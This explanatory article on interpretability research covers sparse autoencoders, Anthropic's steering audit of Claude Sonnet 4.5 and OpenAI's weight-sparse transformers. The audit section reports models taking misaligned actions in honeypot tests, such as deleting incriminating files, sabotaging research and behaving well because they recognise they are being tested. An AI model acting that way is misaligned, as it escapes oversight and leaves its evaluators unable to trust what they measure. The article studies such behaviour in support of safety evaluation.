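The remaining error also shows no sign of going away. At least part of it is information that the dictionary missed, rather than noise such as interference between features in superposition, because larger SAEs find new concepts in what smaller ones left as error. The team suspects that networks contain some clear structure, which explains the main influences on their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. On this view, interpretability research has succeeded with the clear structure and made little progress on the rest.

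Another obstacle is self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate when researchers disable one part. Suppose a component adds 2 to the score of the right answer, and a backup adds 1.5 when that component is disabled. Disabling the component then lowers the score by only 0.5, so the component looks a quarter as important as it is.

The team discusses interpretable training in a single sentence, acknowledging some progress on inherently interpretable models but seeing "no signs that the techniques will become cheap enough" for frontier (the most capable) models. The team offers no cost estimate or experiment to support this. OpenAI had presented its weight-sparse transformers only the month before, so there had been little time to see whether their cost would fall.

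The judgement fits the team's priorities. The team wants its work to pay off within about ten years and especially values work that would help if AGI arrives in two to five. It also thinks very small models are poorly suited to open-ended exploration, because findings may not carry over to frontier models. But it accepts that new architectures take longer than two weeks to assess, and says it would welcome a complex method if it were shown to work on an important task. An interpretable model could in principle meet that standard, if it were affordable at the necessary scale.

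### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

The team's main example comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic tested it on 100 "honeypot" prompts, invented scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. In one, the model could delete evidence of its own misconduct during a gap in the logging. According to the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the earlier Claude Sonnet 4 took misaligned actions on about 11% of the prompts and Sonnet 4.5 on none. But on more than 80% of the prompts, Sonnet 4.5 remarked that it seemed to be in a test, so it might have behaved well only because it recognised the tests.

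To find out, Anthropic's researchers weakened the model's internal representation of being tested. They built some of their steering vectors from pairs of prompts:

v = h("The following is a fictional scenario.") − h("The following is a real scenario.")

Here h is the model's activation vector at the last token of each prompt. Much of what the prompts have in common cancels out, leaving roughly the difference between fiction and reality. While the model worked on a honeypot, the researchers changed its activation x at every token to

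x − αv

where α sets the strength of the change. They tried four vectors of this kind and the directions of ten SAE latents, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". All 14 made the model mention being tested less often. Most left the rate of misaligned actions at zero or raised it to between 1% and 5%, and the highest rate was 8–9%.

According to the DeepMind team, the tests had stopped measuring alignment, and interpretability researchers fixed them. The team says its best steering vector came from a single pair of prompts and that SAEs did no better, despite the enormous effort the field had put into them. In 2024, when it was working on SAEs, the team would have expected them to make it easier to steer against an abstract concept like this one.

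Anthropic's account supports a weaker version of that conclusion, because its experiment wasn't designed to compare the two kinds of vector. The researchers gave the SAE directions a standard length but left the prompt-based vectors at their original lengths, which varied, so one vector may have had a larger effect simply because it changed the activations more. The difference between 8% and 5% is also only three prompts. In longer audits, where another AI model set up the scenarios, Anthropic singled out two vectors that increased several kinds of concerning behaviour. One came from the fiction-and-reality pair and the other was the SAE latent for fake or suspicious content.

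SAEs also helped with a different part of the investigation. The researchers found four of the latents by looking for those that had become more active on misalignment tests during training. This increase was evidence that the model had become more aware of being tested. The case shows that two sentences can produce a useful steering vector with almost no effort, and that SAEs had no clear advantage at steering, although they did contribute to the audit.

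The figure of 8% also needs context, because it comes from only one of three sets of prompts:

| Test | Mentioned being tested, before steering | Misaligned actions before steering | Highest rate after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Sabotage of research | 100% | 0% | a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4 had sabotaged research in over 40% of cases, far more than Sonnet 4.5 did even with steering. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests, but that the model was also "genuinely fairly aligned". The DeepMind team went further in its summary, saying that the tests were measuring evaluation awareness instead of alignment.

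Steering might also cause misbehaviour that the model would never show otherwise. To check this, Anthropic steered with ten random SAE directions, and the model took no misaligned actions. But these had the same length as the other SAE directions, so they are a less exact control for the prompt-based vectors. A vector could contain something related to ethics as well as testing. Anthropic considers this unlikely, because the pairs of prompts don't mention good or bad behaviour, but can't rule it out. In one steered run, the model deleted incriminating files without reasoning about it, which might mean steering had damaged its reasoning. The experiment is good evidence that recognising tests affected the model's behaviour, but 8% isn't an estimate of how often it would misbehave in real use.

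### Gemma Scope 2 and the team's other work

Later in December 2025, the team released a large new collection of sparse dictionaries for Gemma 3, Google's family of open models. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) presents the collection as tools for safety researchers. It covers five model sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, each in a basic and a chat version. Each layer of all ten models has 12 SAEs and eight transcoders, which differ in size, sparsity and other settings.

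The team made several changes to address problems from its earlier tests. It fine-tuned the chat models' SAEs on conversations that included the models' own replies, and it penalised latents that fire too often. To reduce feature absorption, it used a version of the Matryoshka loss, which trains small parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations on their own. This encourages some latents to stay general.

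Half of the transcoders also have a shortcut from input to output. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, the technical paper, write these "skip transcoders" as

y ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ + Wx

where the learned matrix W handles whatever part of the layer's computation is linear. The latents can then concentrate on the rest. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team recommends these over the versions without a shortcut.

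Cross-layer transcoders, the kind Anthropic used for its attribution graphs, are available only for the two smallest model sizes. They grow steeply with depth, because a model with L layers needs L(L + 1)/2 sets of output directions, or 210 for 20 layers and 1,830 for 60. The team also trained crosscoders, SAEs that cover several layers at once, for every model, but limited them to four layers.

In the announcement, the team repeats that fundamental research on SAEs is no longer a priority. The release is mostly consistent with this, because it applies known methods on a larger scale. But McDougall and colleagues describe greater engineering challenges than in the first Gemma Scope, and they developed a new way to start training multi-layer dictionaries without duplicating latents. Their paper is dated September 2025, six months after the team announced the cutback. The team evidently stopped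 treating better SAEs as a main goal but kept doing substantial work to build them for others. In the release, the team doesn't report what share of its time this took.

Much of the interpretability team's other work doesn't involve dictionaries. In a companion post, Google DeepMind listed among its research priorities a "science of misalignment", which would rigorously establish why a model took a harmful action. In a hiring notice, it described a new subteam that would use models' internals to make its products safer. The interpretability team also searched records of Gemini 3 Pro's training for odd behaviour. It found that the model showed some awareness of being tested and signs of frustration, including the line "My trust in reality is fading".

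### Curiosity and breakthroughs

The team argues that a proxy task can test understanding directly, in response to the worry that such tasks reward useful tricks instead. In a project it supervised, Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin compared a model trained to reason step by step with the base model it came from. They suspected that the base model could already backtrack from mistakes but didn't do so at the right times. So they had the base model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance, which supports their explanation.

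The audit of Sonnet 4.5 began with a question rather than a proxy task. By the DeepMind team's own account, Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards believing it was in real use. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result but not very helpful while he is looking for one. The DeepMind team thinks his group can work this way because it has excellent judgement and early access to new models, where there is plenty to discover. Still, the audit is the team's main example, and it is better evidence for simple methods than for choosing a task first.

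A commenter on the DeepMind post, Richard, objected to asking researchers how their work will make a difference. He argued that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had the theories. Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, made a similar case using Galileo, who improved the telescope, impressed the Venetian Senate by spotting distant ships, and then pointed it at the sky for no practical reason. When a reader objected that Galileo had been trying to inform the great debates of his time, Bau agreed and revised the passage. The revised story is closer to the DeepMind team's position, because in it Galileo had a question that observations could help answer.

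The DeepMind team concedes that undirected research may produce the most important insights, and its members disagree about how much of it there should be. It argues only that too many researchers already prefer such work, so an additional researcher would do more good on practical problems. Famous breakthroughs can't settle the question, because they don't show how many similar explorations led nowhere. Bau also believes that questions such as what it means to think are worth answering even without a practical reason, and the team accepts that its North Stars matter less to people who want to answer such questions.

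Another commenter doubted that success on current models predicts success on future ones. Researchers can sometimes get a model to reveal a secret by starting its answer for it with words such as "My secret plan is". More capable models may recognise the trick, so a simple method could do best in today's comparisons but fail later, when it matters most. The commenter suggested testing methods on models that researchers have made aware of such tricks. The reply was that this works for narrow questions, but that real models showing the problem are preferable where they exist.

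### The case for ambitious interpretability

Leo Gao, the first author of OpenAI's paper on weight-sparse transformers, defended the goal of full understanding in his essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The essay expresses his own views, not necessarily OpenAI's. He argues that if researchers know why a safety method works, they can better predict whether it will keep working on new kinds of AI. He compares simpler methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which can mislead a programmer in ways that a debugger would immediately correct.

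Gao also disputes the idea that ambitious work lacks feedback. Researchers can replace a model's activations with the values their explanations predict, and see whether the model still performs as well. He says every existing technique scores zero on the strictest of these measures, which leaves plenty of room for measurable progress. These measures are more demanding than an SAE's reconstruction error because they test the explanation itself. But they wouldn't satisfy the DeepMind team on their own, since a more complete explanation might still not help with a safety problem.

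Gao accepts that weight-sparse training is itself too expensive to scale to frontier models. He hopes that fully understanding a model the size of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, would reveal recurring patterns that make the next model easier to understand. He and the DeepMind team therefore disagree mainly about whether lessons from small, readable models will apply to large ones.

A commenter replied that full understanding is probably impossible, because a model contains more detail than any person can hold in mind. A researcher would have to rule out relevant structure everywhere else in the model to answer even one question with certainty. The commenter saw little reason to call the research ambitious rather than pragmatic if it aims only to give more reliable answers than current methods do. But they wanted most of it to continue, partly because it seemed more likely to remain useful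 if future AI systems are very different.

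## How OpenAI trains weight-sparse transformers and what it found in them

OpenAI also began by decomposing finished models. In 2024, a team led by Leo Gao trained a very large SAE on GPT-4. The SAE left GPT-4 itself unchanged, but replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions lost much of its performance. In November 2025, Gao and five colleagues presented language models that they had trained with nearly all of their weights at zero. These models are much weaker than GPT-4, but some of their mechanisms are simple enough to draw in full.

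### What the GPT-4 dictionary lost

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes a dictionary of 16 million latents, trained on 40 billion tokens using GPT-4's residual stream five sixths of the way through the model. The researchers replaced the L1 penalty with TopK, which keeps the k largest strengths for each token and sets the rest to zero. Training then only has to minimise the reconstruction error. Setting k controls the sparsity directly, and the strengths don't shrink as they do under an L1 penalty.

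The team also largely solved the problem of dead latents. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the latents in its tests stopped firing. The team initialized each latent to respond to the same direction it wrote, and added a second loss that trained dead latents to reconstruct what the others missed. Only 7% of latents in the largest SAE were dead, compared with about 65% in Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet.

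When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, GPT-4's predictions dropped to about the level of a model trained with 10% of its compute. On the more common scale, which compares the loss with the loss from setting the activations to zero, the same SAE scored 98.2%. They preferred the comparison with compute because zeroing the residual stream does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction gets a high score.

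Larger language models also needed larger SAEs to reach the same error. OpenAI's announcement, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), estimates that fully mapping a frontier model's concepts might take billions or trillions of latents. Many of the GPT-4 SAE's 16 million latents had no clear meaning. Like any SAE, it didn't show how the model computed its features or used them.

### OpenAI's reason for a new approach

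By 2025, researchers could use transcoders to trace connections between features, as Anthropic did in its attribution graphs. Gao and colleagues object in their paper on weight-sparse transformers that the resulting circuits are readable because they abstract away computations that researchers only partly understand. They later presented the paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. If they are right, the circuits may reflect the chosen abstraction as well as the model's own mechanisms. In Anthropic's Copenhagen example, ordinary and cross-layer transcoders gave different accounts of the same step.

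Gao gave another reason in a talk, according to a listener's notes. The connections between latents in two successive transcoders remain dense even when the latents themselves are readable. He expected real relationships between concepts to be sparse, so he wanted to limit connections as well as active features. In a transformer, connections are weights, so limiting them means setting most weights to zero.

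OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the project's "central research bet" that a network with many more neurons, but only a few dozen connections for each, may be simpler to understand. OpenAI presented the method as a complement to analysing ordinary models after training. In a summary of the paper, Gao said his goal is a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps one as capable as GPT-3.

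### How the training works

The models have nearly the same architecture as GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019. Most have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers, which the researchers call channels. They were trained on Python code that two of OpenAI's larger models generated. About 10 billion tokens are deliberately simple and repetitive, and another 25 billion are closer to ordinary Python. The researchers hoped that simple code would let interesting circuits appear in small models.

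Each training step has two parts:

1. AdamW, a standard training algorithm, adjusts all the weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, including those that are currently zero.
2. In each weight matrix, the training program keeps a fixed number of weights, the ones furthest from zero, and sets the others to zero.

For example, take a matrix of four weights that may have only two nonzero ones:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
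|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.90 | −0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| After AdamW | 0.88 | −0.03 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| After the cut | 0.88 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |

The third connection has replaced the second. Unlike in the toy networks of Jermyn and colleagues, training therefore determines which connections are kept, and these can change as training continues.

Each matrix starts fully dense, and its limit on nonzero weights falls linearly over the first half of training, or over the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. The sparsest models keep about one weight in 1,000. Gao and colleagues found that sparser models need a larger step size, so they multiply the usual one by 1/√L, where L is the number of nonzero weights. Cutting L by a factor of 100 therefore makes the steps ten times larger. Without this adjustment, lowering the limit gradually brought no benefit.

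The limit also applies to the embeddings (the initial vectors for each token) and the biases. The one large exception is a table that adjusts the score of each possible next token according to the current token. The vocabulary has 2,048 tokens, so the table has about 4.2 million entries. Each entry is easy to interpret, and the table means the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens often follow one another.

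A second, milder limit applies to activations. The model keeps only the quarter of activations furthest from zero when a layer reads from the residual stream, processes the information or writes its result. The limit does not apply to the residual stream itself.

The researchers also replaced LayerNorm with RMSNorm, which rescales a vector without shifting it, so any neuron value of zero is still zero in the next layer's input.

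### Why scarce connections discourage spreading a concept out

An ordinary network can spread a concept over many neurons without using extra weights, because all its neurons are already connected to the next layer. When connections are limited, spreading a concept uses up connections the model could have used for something else.

Suppose one neuron computes a concept that five later neurons need. If the model stores the concept in one residual channel, it needs six weights, one to write the concept and five to read it. If it spreads the concept over ten channels, it needs 60 weights, ten to write it and 50 to read it.

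Superposition also requires more nonzero weights. In the triangle example from *Toy Models of Superposition*, three features share two dimensions. Reading them back takes five nonzero weights, because two of the three feature directions use both dimensions. It would take three if each feature had its own dimension.

The model can have those extra dimensions because the limit applies to the number of nonzero weights, not the number of neurons or channels. Researchers can widen a model without raising the limit, although the added zeros still take computation on current hardware. In an ordinary transformer, adding neurons always adds weights.

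Weight sparsity favors separating concepts during training but doesn't guarantee it. A neuron with a single input is still polysemantic if that input mixes concepts. And if two unrelated concepts require the same output, training might produce one neuron for both because that takes fewer connections.

### How the researchers measure a circuit

To test whether the models were easier to understand, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of Python code. In one task, it has to close a string with the kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to continue with `.add` if a variable was created as a set and `+=` if it was created as a string. A third task is to predict `in` after the start of a `for` loop and a colon after the start of a `while` loop.

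For each task, OpenAI's researchers look for the smallest part of the model that can still do it, and they describe this circuit as a set of nodes and edges. A node is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a single residual channel at the point where a layer reads from it or writes to it. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. For example, a neuron that reads from one residual channel and writes to another forms a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

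Trying every possible set of nodes would take far too long, so the researchers train a mask. Each node has a number τ between −1 and 1, and its activation x becomes

H(τ) · x + (1 − H(τ)) · x̄

where H(τ) is 1 if τ is positive and 0 otherwise, and x̄ is the node's average activation over the training text. A node with a positive τ works normally. Any other node stays at its average, which removes what it could reveal about the current input but keeps the typical level that other nodes may rely on. The same nodes must serve for every prompt in the task and every token in the prompt.

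The model's own weights stay fixed while the mask trains to minimise

task loss + c × (number of nodes kept)

where c determines how much a small circuit matters. H jumps from 0 to 1, so it has no useful gradient, and the training program uses the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve instead. Afterwards, a search adjusts the number of nodes until the circuit only just reaches a loss of 0.15. That corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%, while guessing between two options gives a loss of 0.69.

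Pruning results depend heavily on the settings, so the researchers tune them with 256 runs for each combination of model and task. They also rescale the circuit's final scores because pruned models are often overconfident or underconfident. They say they aren't sure this rescaling is justified in general.

Finally, they count the edges between the remaining nodes and take the geometric mean over the 20 tasks, so that a few large circuits don't dominate the result. For two circuits with 10 and 1,000 edges, the geometric mean is 100, compared with an ordinary average of 505.

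### Circuits about 16 times smaller

Gao and colleagues compared a weight-sparse model with a dense model that predicted Python code about equally well. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller.

Some of this difference probably comes from counting edges rather than nodes. If a circuit has ten neurons that read from ten channels, a dense model has an edge between each neuron and each channel, or 100 in total. A sparse circuit with the same number of nodes might have only ten edges. Counting edges is still reasonable, since a complete explanation of a circuit has to account for all of them. But a 16-fold difference in edges doesn't mean that the dense model uses 16 times as many neurons.

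When the researchers fixed every node outside a circuit at its average value, the model could still do the task. When they instead fixed only the nodes in the circuit, the model's performance collapsed. The second test matters because a group of nodes might be able to do a task alone even if the full model uses other nodes for it. These tests don't establish that the nodes work the same way after pruning as before, and *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a later replication, argues that they may not.

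The researchers then varied the number of nonzero weights, from 0.9 million to 14.8 million, and the total size of the model:

| Change | Prediction of Python code | Circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer nonzero weights, same total size | worse | smaller |
| Larger total size, same number of nonzero weights | better | smaller |
| More training text | better | usually larger |

The result in the second row is the most encouraging. A wider model can do anything a narrower one can by ignoring its extra neurons, so it should predict at least as well. If the total number of connections stays the same, each neuron also has fewer of them. However, the researchers couldn't get beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. The third row suggests that better-trained models may be harder to interpret, though the researchers report this only for training runs of about the length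 they used.

### A complete circuit for closing a string

A circuit can have few edges and still be hard to understand, so the researchers worked out three circuits by hand, taking about a day for each. They picked tasks whose circuits looked simple, so these three are not typical.

The simplest one closes strings. In the training text, a string inside a function call usually begins with the token `("` or `('`, and the model has to end it with `")` or `')`. The circuit works as follows:

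1. The embeddings record an opening double quote in one residual channel and an opening single quote in another.
2. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects double quotes and another detects single quotes. Together they write to two more channels. Channel 985 is positive for either kind of quote, while channel 460 is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
3. An attention head in a later layer finds the opening quote and copies its type to the last token.
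4. The head writes the type to channel 83, which determines the closing quote.

An attention head compares a *query* from the current token with a *key* from each earlier token, and uses the results to decide how much of each token's *value* to copy. Here the key comes from channel 985 and the value from channel 460:

| Earlier token | Key: is this an opening quote? | Value: which kind? |
|---|---|---|
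| `("` | high | positive |
| `('` | high | negative |
| Anything else | about zero | about zero |

The query is practically constant, so the head always attends to a quote. For example, if the opening quote scores 5 and each of 20 other tokens scores 0, the softmax gives the quote e⁵/(e⁵ + 20), or about 88% of the attention. The other tokens have values near zero, so the head's output almost entirely encodes the quote's type.

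The circuit has 12 nodes. The MLP layer reads two channels, has two relevant neurons and writes to two channels. The attention layer reads those two channels, uses a query, a key and a value, and writes to one channel. There are nine edges: one into each neuron, two out of each neuron, one each into the key and the value, and one out of the value. The query needs no edge because it is constant. To check this, the researchers fixed the query for all training text, and the loss rose by only 0.000026 per token.

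The circuit applies to every prompt in the task, whereas an attribution graph describes one prompt. Unlike Anthropic's graphs, the circuit also explains why the head attends to the opening quote.

The four main components (the two neurons, the query-key pair and the value) have only 41 edges to the rest of the network, including the nine in the circuit. Gao and colleagues therefore think that a researcher could have found this circuit by following the weights, without using a set of examples to locate it. They looked at channel 83 across all the training text. It is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. They chose this channel as an especially clear case, and some of the circuit's other nodes respond to more than one thing outside the task.

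### Counting brackets, and two failures that the circuit predicted

The second circuit determines whether the model should write one closing bracket for a flat list or two for a list within a list. To do this, the model has to track how deeply the brackets are nested.

The embedding of an opening bracket writes to three residual channels, which an attention head in layer 2 adds up into one value. This head has a query near zero and the same key everywhere, so it pays equal attention to every token. Attention weights always sum to 1, so the head can't count the brackets and computes an average:

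depth signal ∝ (number of opening brackets) / (number of tokens)

A head in layer 4 uses an attention sink to turn this depth signal into a yes-or-no answer. A sink is an extra entry that competes with the tokens for attention but contributes nothing to the output. The depth signal determines the head's query, and so whether the sink or a token gets most of the attention. If the sink has a score of 10 and the highest-scoring token has 5, the sink gets more than 99% of the attention and the head writes almost nothing. If the token has 15 instead, it gets more than 99% and the head signals a nested list.

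Anyone who knows that the model is averaging can predict when it will fail. In the following invented example, it reports a nested list when the average is above 0.07:

| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Closing brackets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | one (correct) |
| Short nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | two (correct) |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 25 | 0.08 | two (wrong) |
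| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | one (wrong) |

Both failures occurred in the full model. When the researchers put an unmatched opening bracket in a comment above a flat list, the model closed the list with two brackets. When they made a nested list long enough, the model closed it with only one, as did the pruned circuit.

These are good tests because the researchers hadn't used such inputs to find the circuit. The model's probability of answering correctly on long lists fell together with the depth signal, as the explanation implies. The failure alone would be weak evidence, since any small model might struggle with long lists. Gao and colleagues found that dense models of similar ability also fail on them. Those models may use a similar average, though nobody has traced the corresponding circuit in them.

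This circuit took more manual work than the first. The researchers merged some components that seemed redundant and rescaled two activations to compensate, which they admit can hide superposition. For example, a head in layer 3 appeared only to amplify the depth signal from layer 2. To test this, they replaced its contribution with a multiple of the earlier signal. The loss over the training text rose by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 when they removed the contribution altogether, so the head was mostly but not completely redundant.

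The circuit is also harder to separate from the rest of the model. Its six main channels have 283 edges, and the components the researchers left out of their description have another 1,217. They doubt they could have traced it without examples of the task.

OpenAI's researchers explain the third circuit less completely. It tracks whether a variable called `current` is a set or a string. When the code defines the variable, one attention head copies the variable's name onto the token for the set or string. When the variable appears again, a second head uses the name to find that token and copies the type from it. The attention channels involved have 100 edges to the rest of the network.

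### What remained polysemantic

Many nodes in the sparse models still have several meanings. In the circuits for harder tasks, a concept is often spread over several nodes that also have other functions, though much less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest that a small amount of superposition may be worth having even when connections are scarce, or that the models may be too narrow. The models' layers have thousands of neurons or channels, while large SAEs have millions of latents.

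The strongest evidence about typical weights comes from *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, another ICML 2026 paper. It uses a language model to write a short explanation of when a given weight matters, then tests the explanation automatically on new text. The text comes from the full range of the training data, so a weight can't pass just because it has a clear role in one task. The explanations held up for 17–35% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models and for 5–9% in two dense ones. Sparse training clearly helped, but even in the better sparse model the method left about two thirds of the nonzero weights unexplained. Some of those may have a meaning that the language model failed to find.

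A node with one meaning can also be hard to explain if its exact strength matters. The depth signal, for example, has different levels outside a list, inside a flat list and inside a nested one. To see how often exact strength matters, the researchers forced every node in a circuit to take one of only two values. The circuits could often still perform their tasks, and they did so better in larger models with the same number of nonzero weights. Allowing more nonzero weights also helped, even though it made the circuits larger. The results were noisy, but they suggest that the models with the smallest circuits aren't the easiest to understand in every respect.

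### More active neurons without blurred features

In an SAE, sparsity comes only from limiting how many latents are active. Researchers can't relax this limit much, because the SAE could then reconstruct its input from mixtures of latents that mean nothing individually. In Anthropic's smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, fewer than one latent in 3,000 was active on an average token.

OpenAI's models allow one in four activations to be nonzero. According to Gao and colleagues, sparse weights allow more neurons to be active before features become polysemantic. The limit on connections already discourages feature mixing, so the limit on activations can be looser. The difference from Anthropic's SAEs is smaller in absolute numbers, since a quarter of 2,048 channels is 512 and the SAEs had up to 300 active latents.

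Making the weights sparser also made the activations in the residual stream sparser, with more of them close to zero and a few much larger. A moderate limit on activations improved the trade-off between circuit size and prediction, but a stricter limit made it worse again. This experiment measured circuit size, not the number of meanings per neuron, so it supports the claim about polysemantic features only indirectly.

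The researchers expect that a mixture-of-experts design, which runs only some blocks of neurons on each input, could similarly let a model have more nonzero weights without making its computations harder to separate.

### How far this answers the case from 2023

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues said they didn't believe architectural changes could make a language model fully monosemantic, and many nodes in OpenAI's models are indeed still polysemantic. But researchers didn't need full monosemanticity to understand circuits. They could read the string circuit completely even though some of its nodes have other uses, and they understood the bracket circuit well enough to predict mistakes. Anthropic's broader conclusion that training models to be readable was "non-viable" therefore looks too strong, at least for small models.

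The results also fit the reasoning behind Anthropic's conclusion. Anthropic used its four-feature example to argue against very sparse activations, and OpenAI likewise found that making activations too sparse was counterproductive. OpenAI made progress by limiting the weights instead and by adding neurons without adding connections. Anthropic's example doesn't rule out either approach.

The main untested question is whether OpenAI's weight-sparse training works for the enormous number of rare features in ordinary language. The simple Python code OpenAI used contains far fewer obscure people, places and ideas than the text that commercial models learn from. A model with enough neurons to separate quotation marks from brackets may still have too few to give each minor public figure a separate neuron.

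## Cost, faithfulness and use of weight-sparse models

According to Gao and colleagues, a weight-sparse transformer needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as an equally capable dense model. They don't expect the method to produce frontier models, and they propose other uses for it. The method's value also depends on whether the small circuits accurately describe how the full models work, and a 2026 replication raised doubts about that.

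### Why the zeros save so little computation

A weight of zero needs no multiplication, so in principle a layer with one nonzero weight in 1,000 should need only a thousandth of the usual multiplications. But the chips that train language models get most of their speed from tensor cores, which multiply large blocks of numbers at once, and OpenAI's method scatters the nonzero weights irregularly. At one in 1,000, a block of 128 by 256 weights still contains about 33 nonzero weights, so the chip can't skip the block.

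The same chips have general-purpose units that can skip individual zeros, but on the H100, a common AI chip, these manage only about 60 trillion operations per second, against about 989 trillion for the tensor cores. Gao and colleagues found that the slower units are still the better choice when fewer than 1% of the weights are nonzero. The chips also support a regular pattern with at least two zeros in every group of four weights, but this can at most double the speed. The researchers argue that even a chip designed for sparse models couldn't match dense ones, because connecting any weight to any arithmetic unit takes extra space.

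Training also limits how much computation sparse weights can save. Each training step involves three large multiplications per weight matrix. The first computes the layer's output, the second passes the error back to earlier layers, and the third works out how each weight should change. Only the first two use the sparse weights. The third multiplies two dense matrices, and its full result is needed because a weight that is now zero may grow enough to replace another. In a dense model, the three multiplications take about the same amount of computation, so even if sparsity eliminated the first two, a training step would still take about a third as much computation as a dense one.

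AdamW also stores running averages for every weight, including those set to zero. Models trained worse when the researchers kept these averages only for the most important weights. The limit on nonzero weights falls gradually, so the matrices are far from sparse for much of training.

Many neurons also die during training, which wastes the computation spent on them. To prevent this, the training program usually leaves each neuron at least four nonzero weights. This minimum raises the loss, and the researchers aren't sure they would use it again.

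Some of these resource requirements should fall. The code from the 2026 replication trained models about three times faster than OpenAI's, and Gao and colleagues think the problems with training are tractable. They are much more pessimistic about the mismatch with hardware, and conclude that it will be "infeasible" to train readable frontier models from scratch this way or to explain existing ones fully. A month later, Google DeepMind published doubts about the resources interpretable models require, which are consistent with OpenAI's assessment of this method.

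### Two uses for an expensive method

Gao and colleagues first propose building a series of readable research models, up to about GPT-3's level of ability. If sparse and dense transformers learn similar circuits, researchers could find recurring patterns in the readable models and look for them in frontier models.

A little evidence supports this similarity. Sparse and dense models tend to predict the same tokens poorly, about as consistently as two dense models trained from different random starting points. But models could predict the same tokens poorly and still process them differently. The bracket circuit is somewhat better evidence, because the long lists that should cause errors in it also caused errors in dense models.

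Weight-sparse models are currently limited to tens of millions of nonzero weights, so they are still far from matching GPT-3. If the compute penalty stayed the same at larger scales, a sparse model as capable as GPT-3 would take 100 to 1,000 times GPT-3's compute.

They also propose explaining only part of a frontier model by training a sparse model to match it on a narrow but important range of inputs, such as those involving deception or refusal. The result might support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The approach would require a way to translate between the two models, and Gao and colleagues have tested one on small models.

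### Bridges between a sparse and a dense model

They start with a trained dense model and train a sparse model with the same number of layers alongside it. Before each attention layer and each MLP layer, a *bridge* connects the two residual streams. Each bridge has two parts:

- The encoder f turns the dense model's activations into the sparse model's. It is a linear map that keeps only the values furthest from zero.
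- The decoder g is a linear map in the other direction.

Training combines four goals. The sparse model still has to predict text, as usual. The bridges also have to translate accurately, which means minimising

Σᵢ NMSE(fᵢ(hᵢᵈ), hᵢˢ) + NMSE(gᵢ(hᵢˢ), hᵢᵈ)

where hᵢᵈ and hᵢˢ are the dense and sparse models' activations at place i, and NMSE is the squared error relative to the size of the target.

An accurate translation could still miss a small component that matters for the output, so the other two goals use hybrid models. In one, the dense model runs up to place i, the encoder translates its activations, and the sparse model runs from there. In the other, the sparse model starts and the dense model finishes. Training adjusts the sparse model so that both hybrids make nearly the same predictions as the original dense model.

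Ideally, training would cover every mixture of sparse and dense layers. A model with four attention layers and four MLP layers has 2⁸, or 256, such mixtures. Gao and colleagues used only the hybrids that switch once between sparse and dense layers. There are 16 of these if the switch can happen at any of eight places and in either direction.

Gao et al. point out that each bridge is a kind of sparse autoencoder (SAE) whose latents are the sparse model's residual activations. Bridges therefore combine dictionary learning with interpretable training, using a model trained to be readable to decompose one that has already been trained. Unlike a series of separate SAEs, the sparse model must compute each set of latents from the previous set using few weights. This addresses Gao's criticism that connections between transcoder latents stay dense, but a bridged model has far fewer latents at each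 location than a large SAE.

To test the bridges, the researchers changed one channel in a sparse model and translated the change into the dense model. They took the channel's activation on the actual prompt, xₜ at token t, and on a contrasting prompt, x′ₜ. They then added

α(x′ₜ − xₜ)d

to the dense model's activations at each token, where d is the direction that the bridge assigns to the channel, apart from a correction for scale, and α sets the strength from 0 to 1.

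They report two cases, both in the same four-layer dense model. In the first, the channel encoded which kind of quotation mark had opened a string. The researchers used a prompt containing a double-quoted string and moved the channel towards its value for a single-quoted one. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply.

In the second, the channel was strongly negative on lines of code that begin with `if`, `while` or `except` and should end in a colon. The prompt ended with `return True`, which should be followed by a new line, not a colon. When the researchers moved the channel towards its value for `while True`, a colon became more likely, but the effect was weaker.

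Gao and colleagues call this work preliminary. It shows that some channels in the sparse model correspond to directions that affect the dense model's output. Researchers can often find such directions with much less compute, as Anthropic did with pairs of prompts when it audited Claude Sonnet 4.5. A bridge would be worth the extra compute if researchers could also use the sparse model to learn how the dense model computes the feature. The two cases don't test this.

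### Circuits that change when the rest of the model is removed

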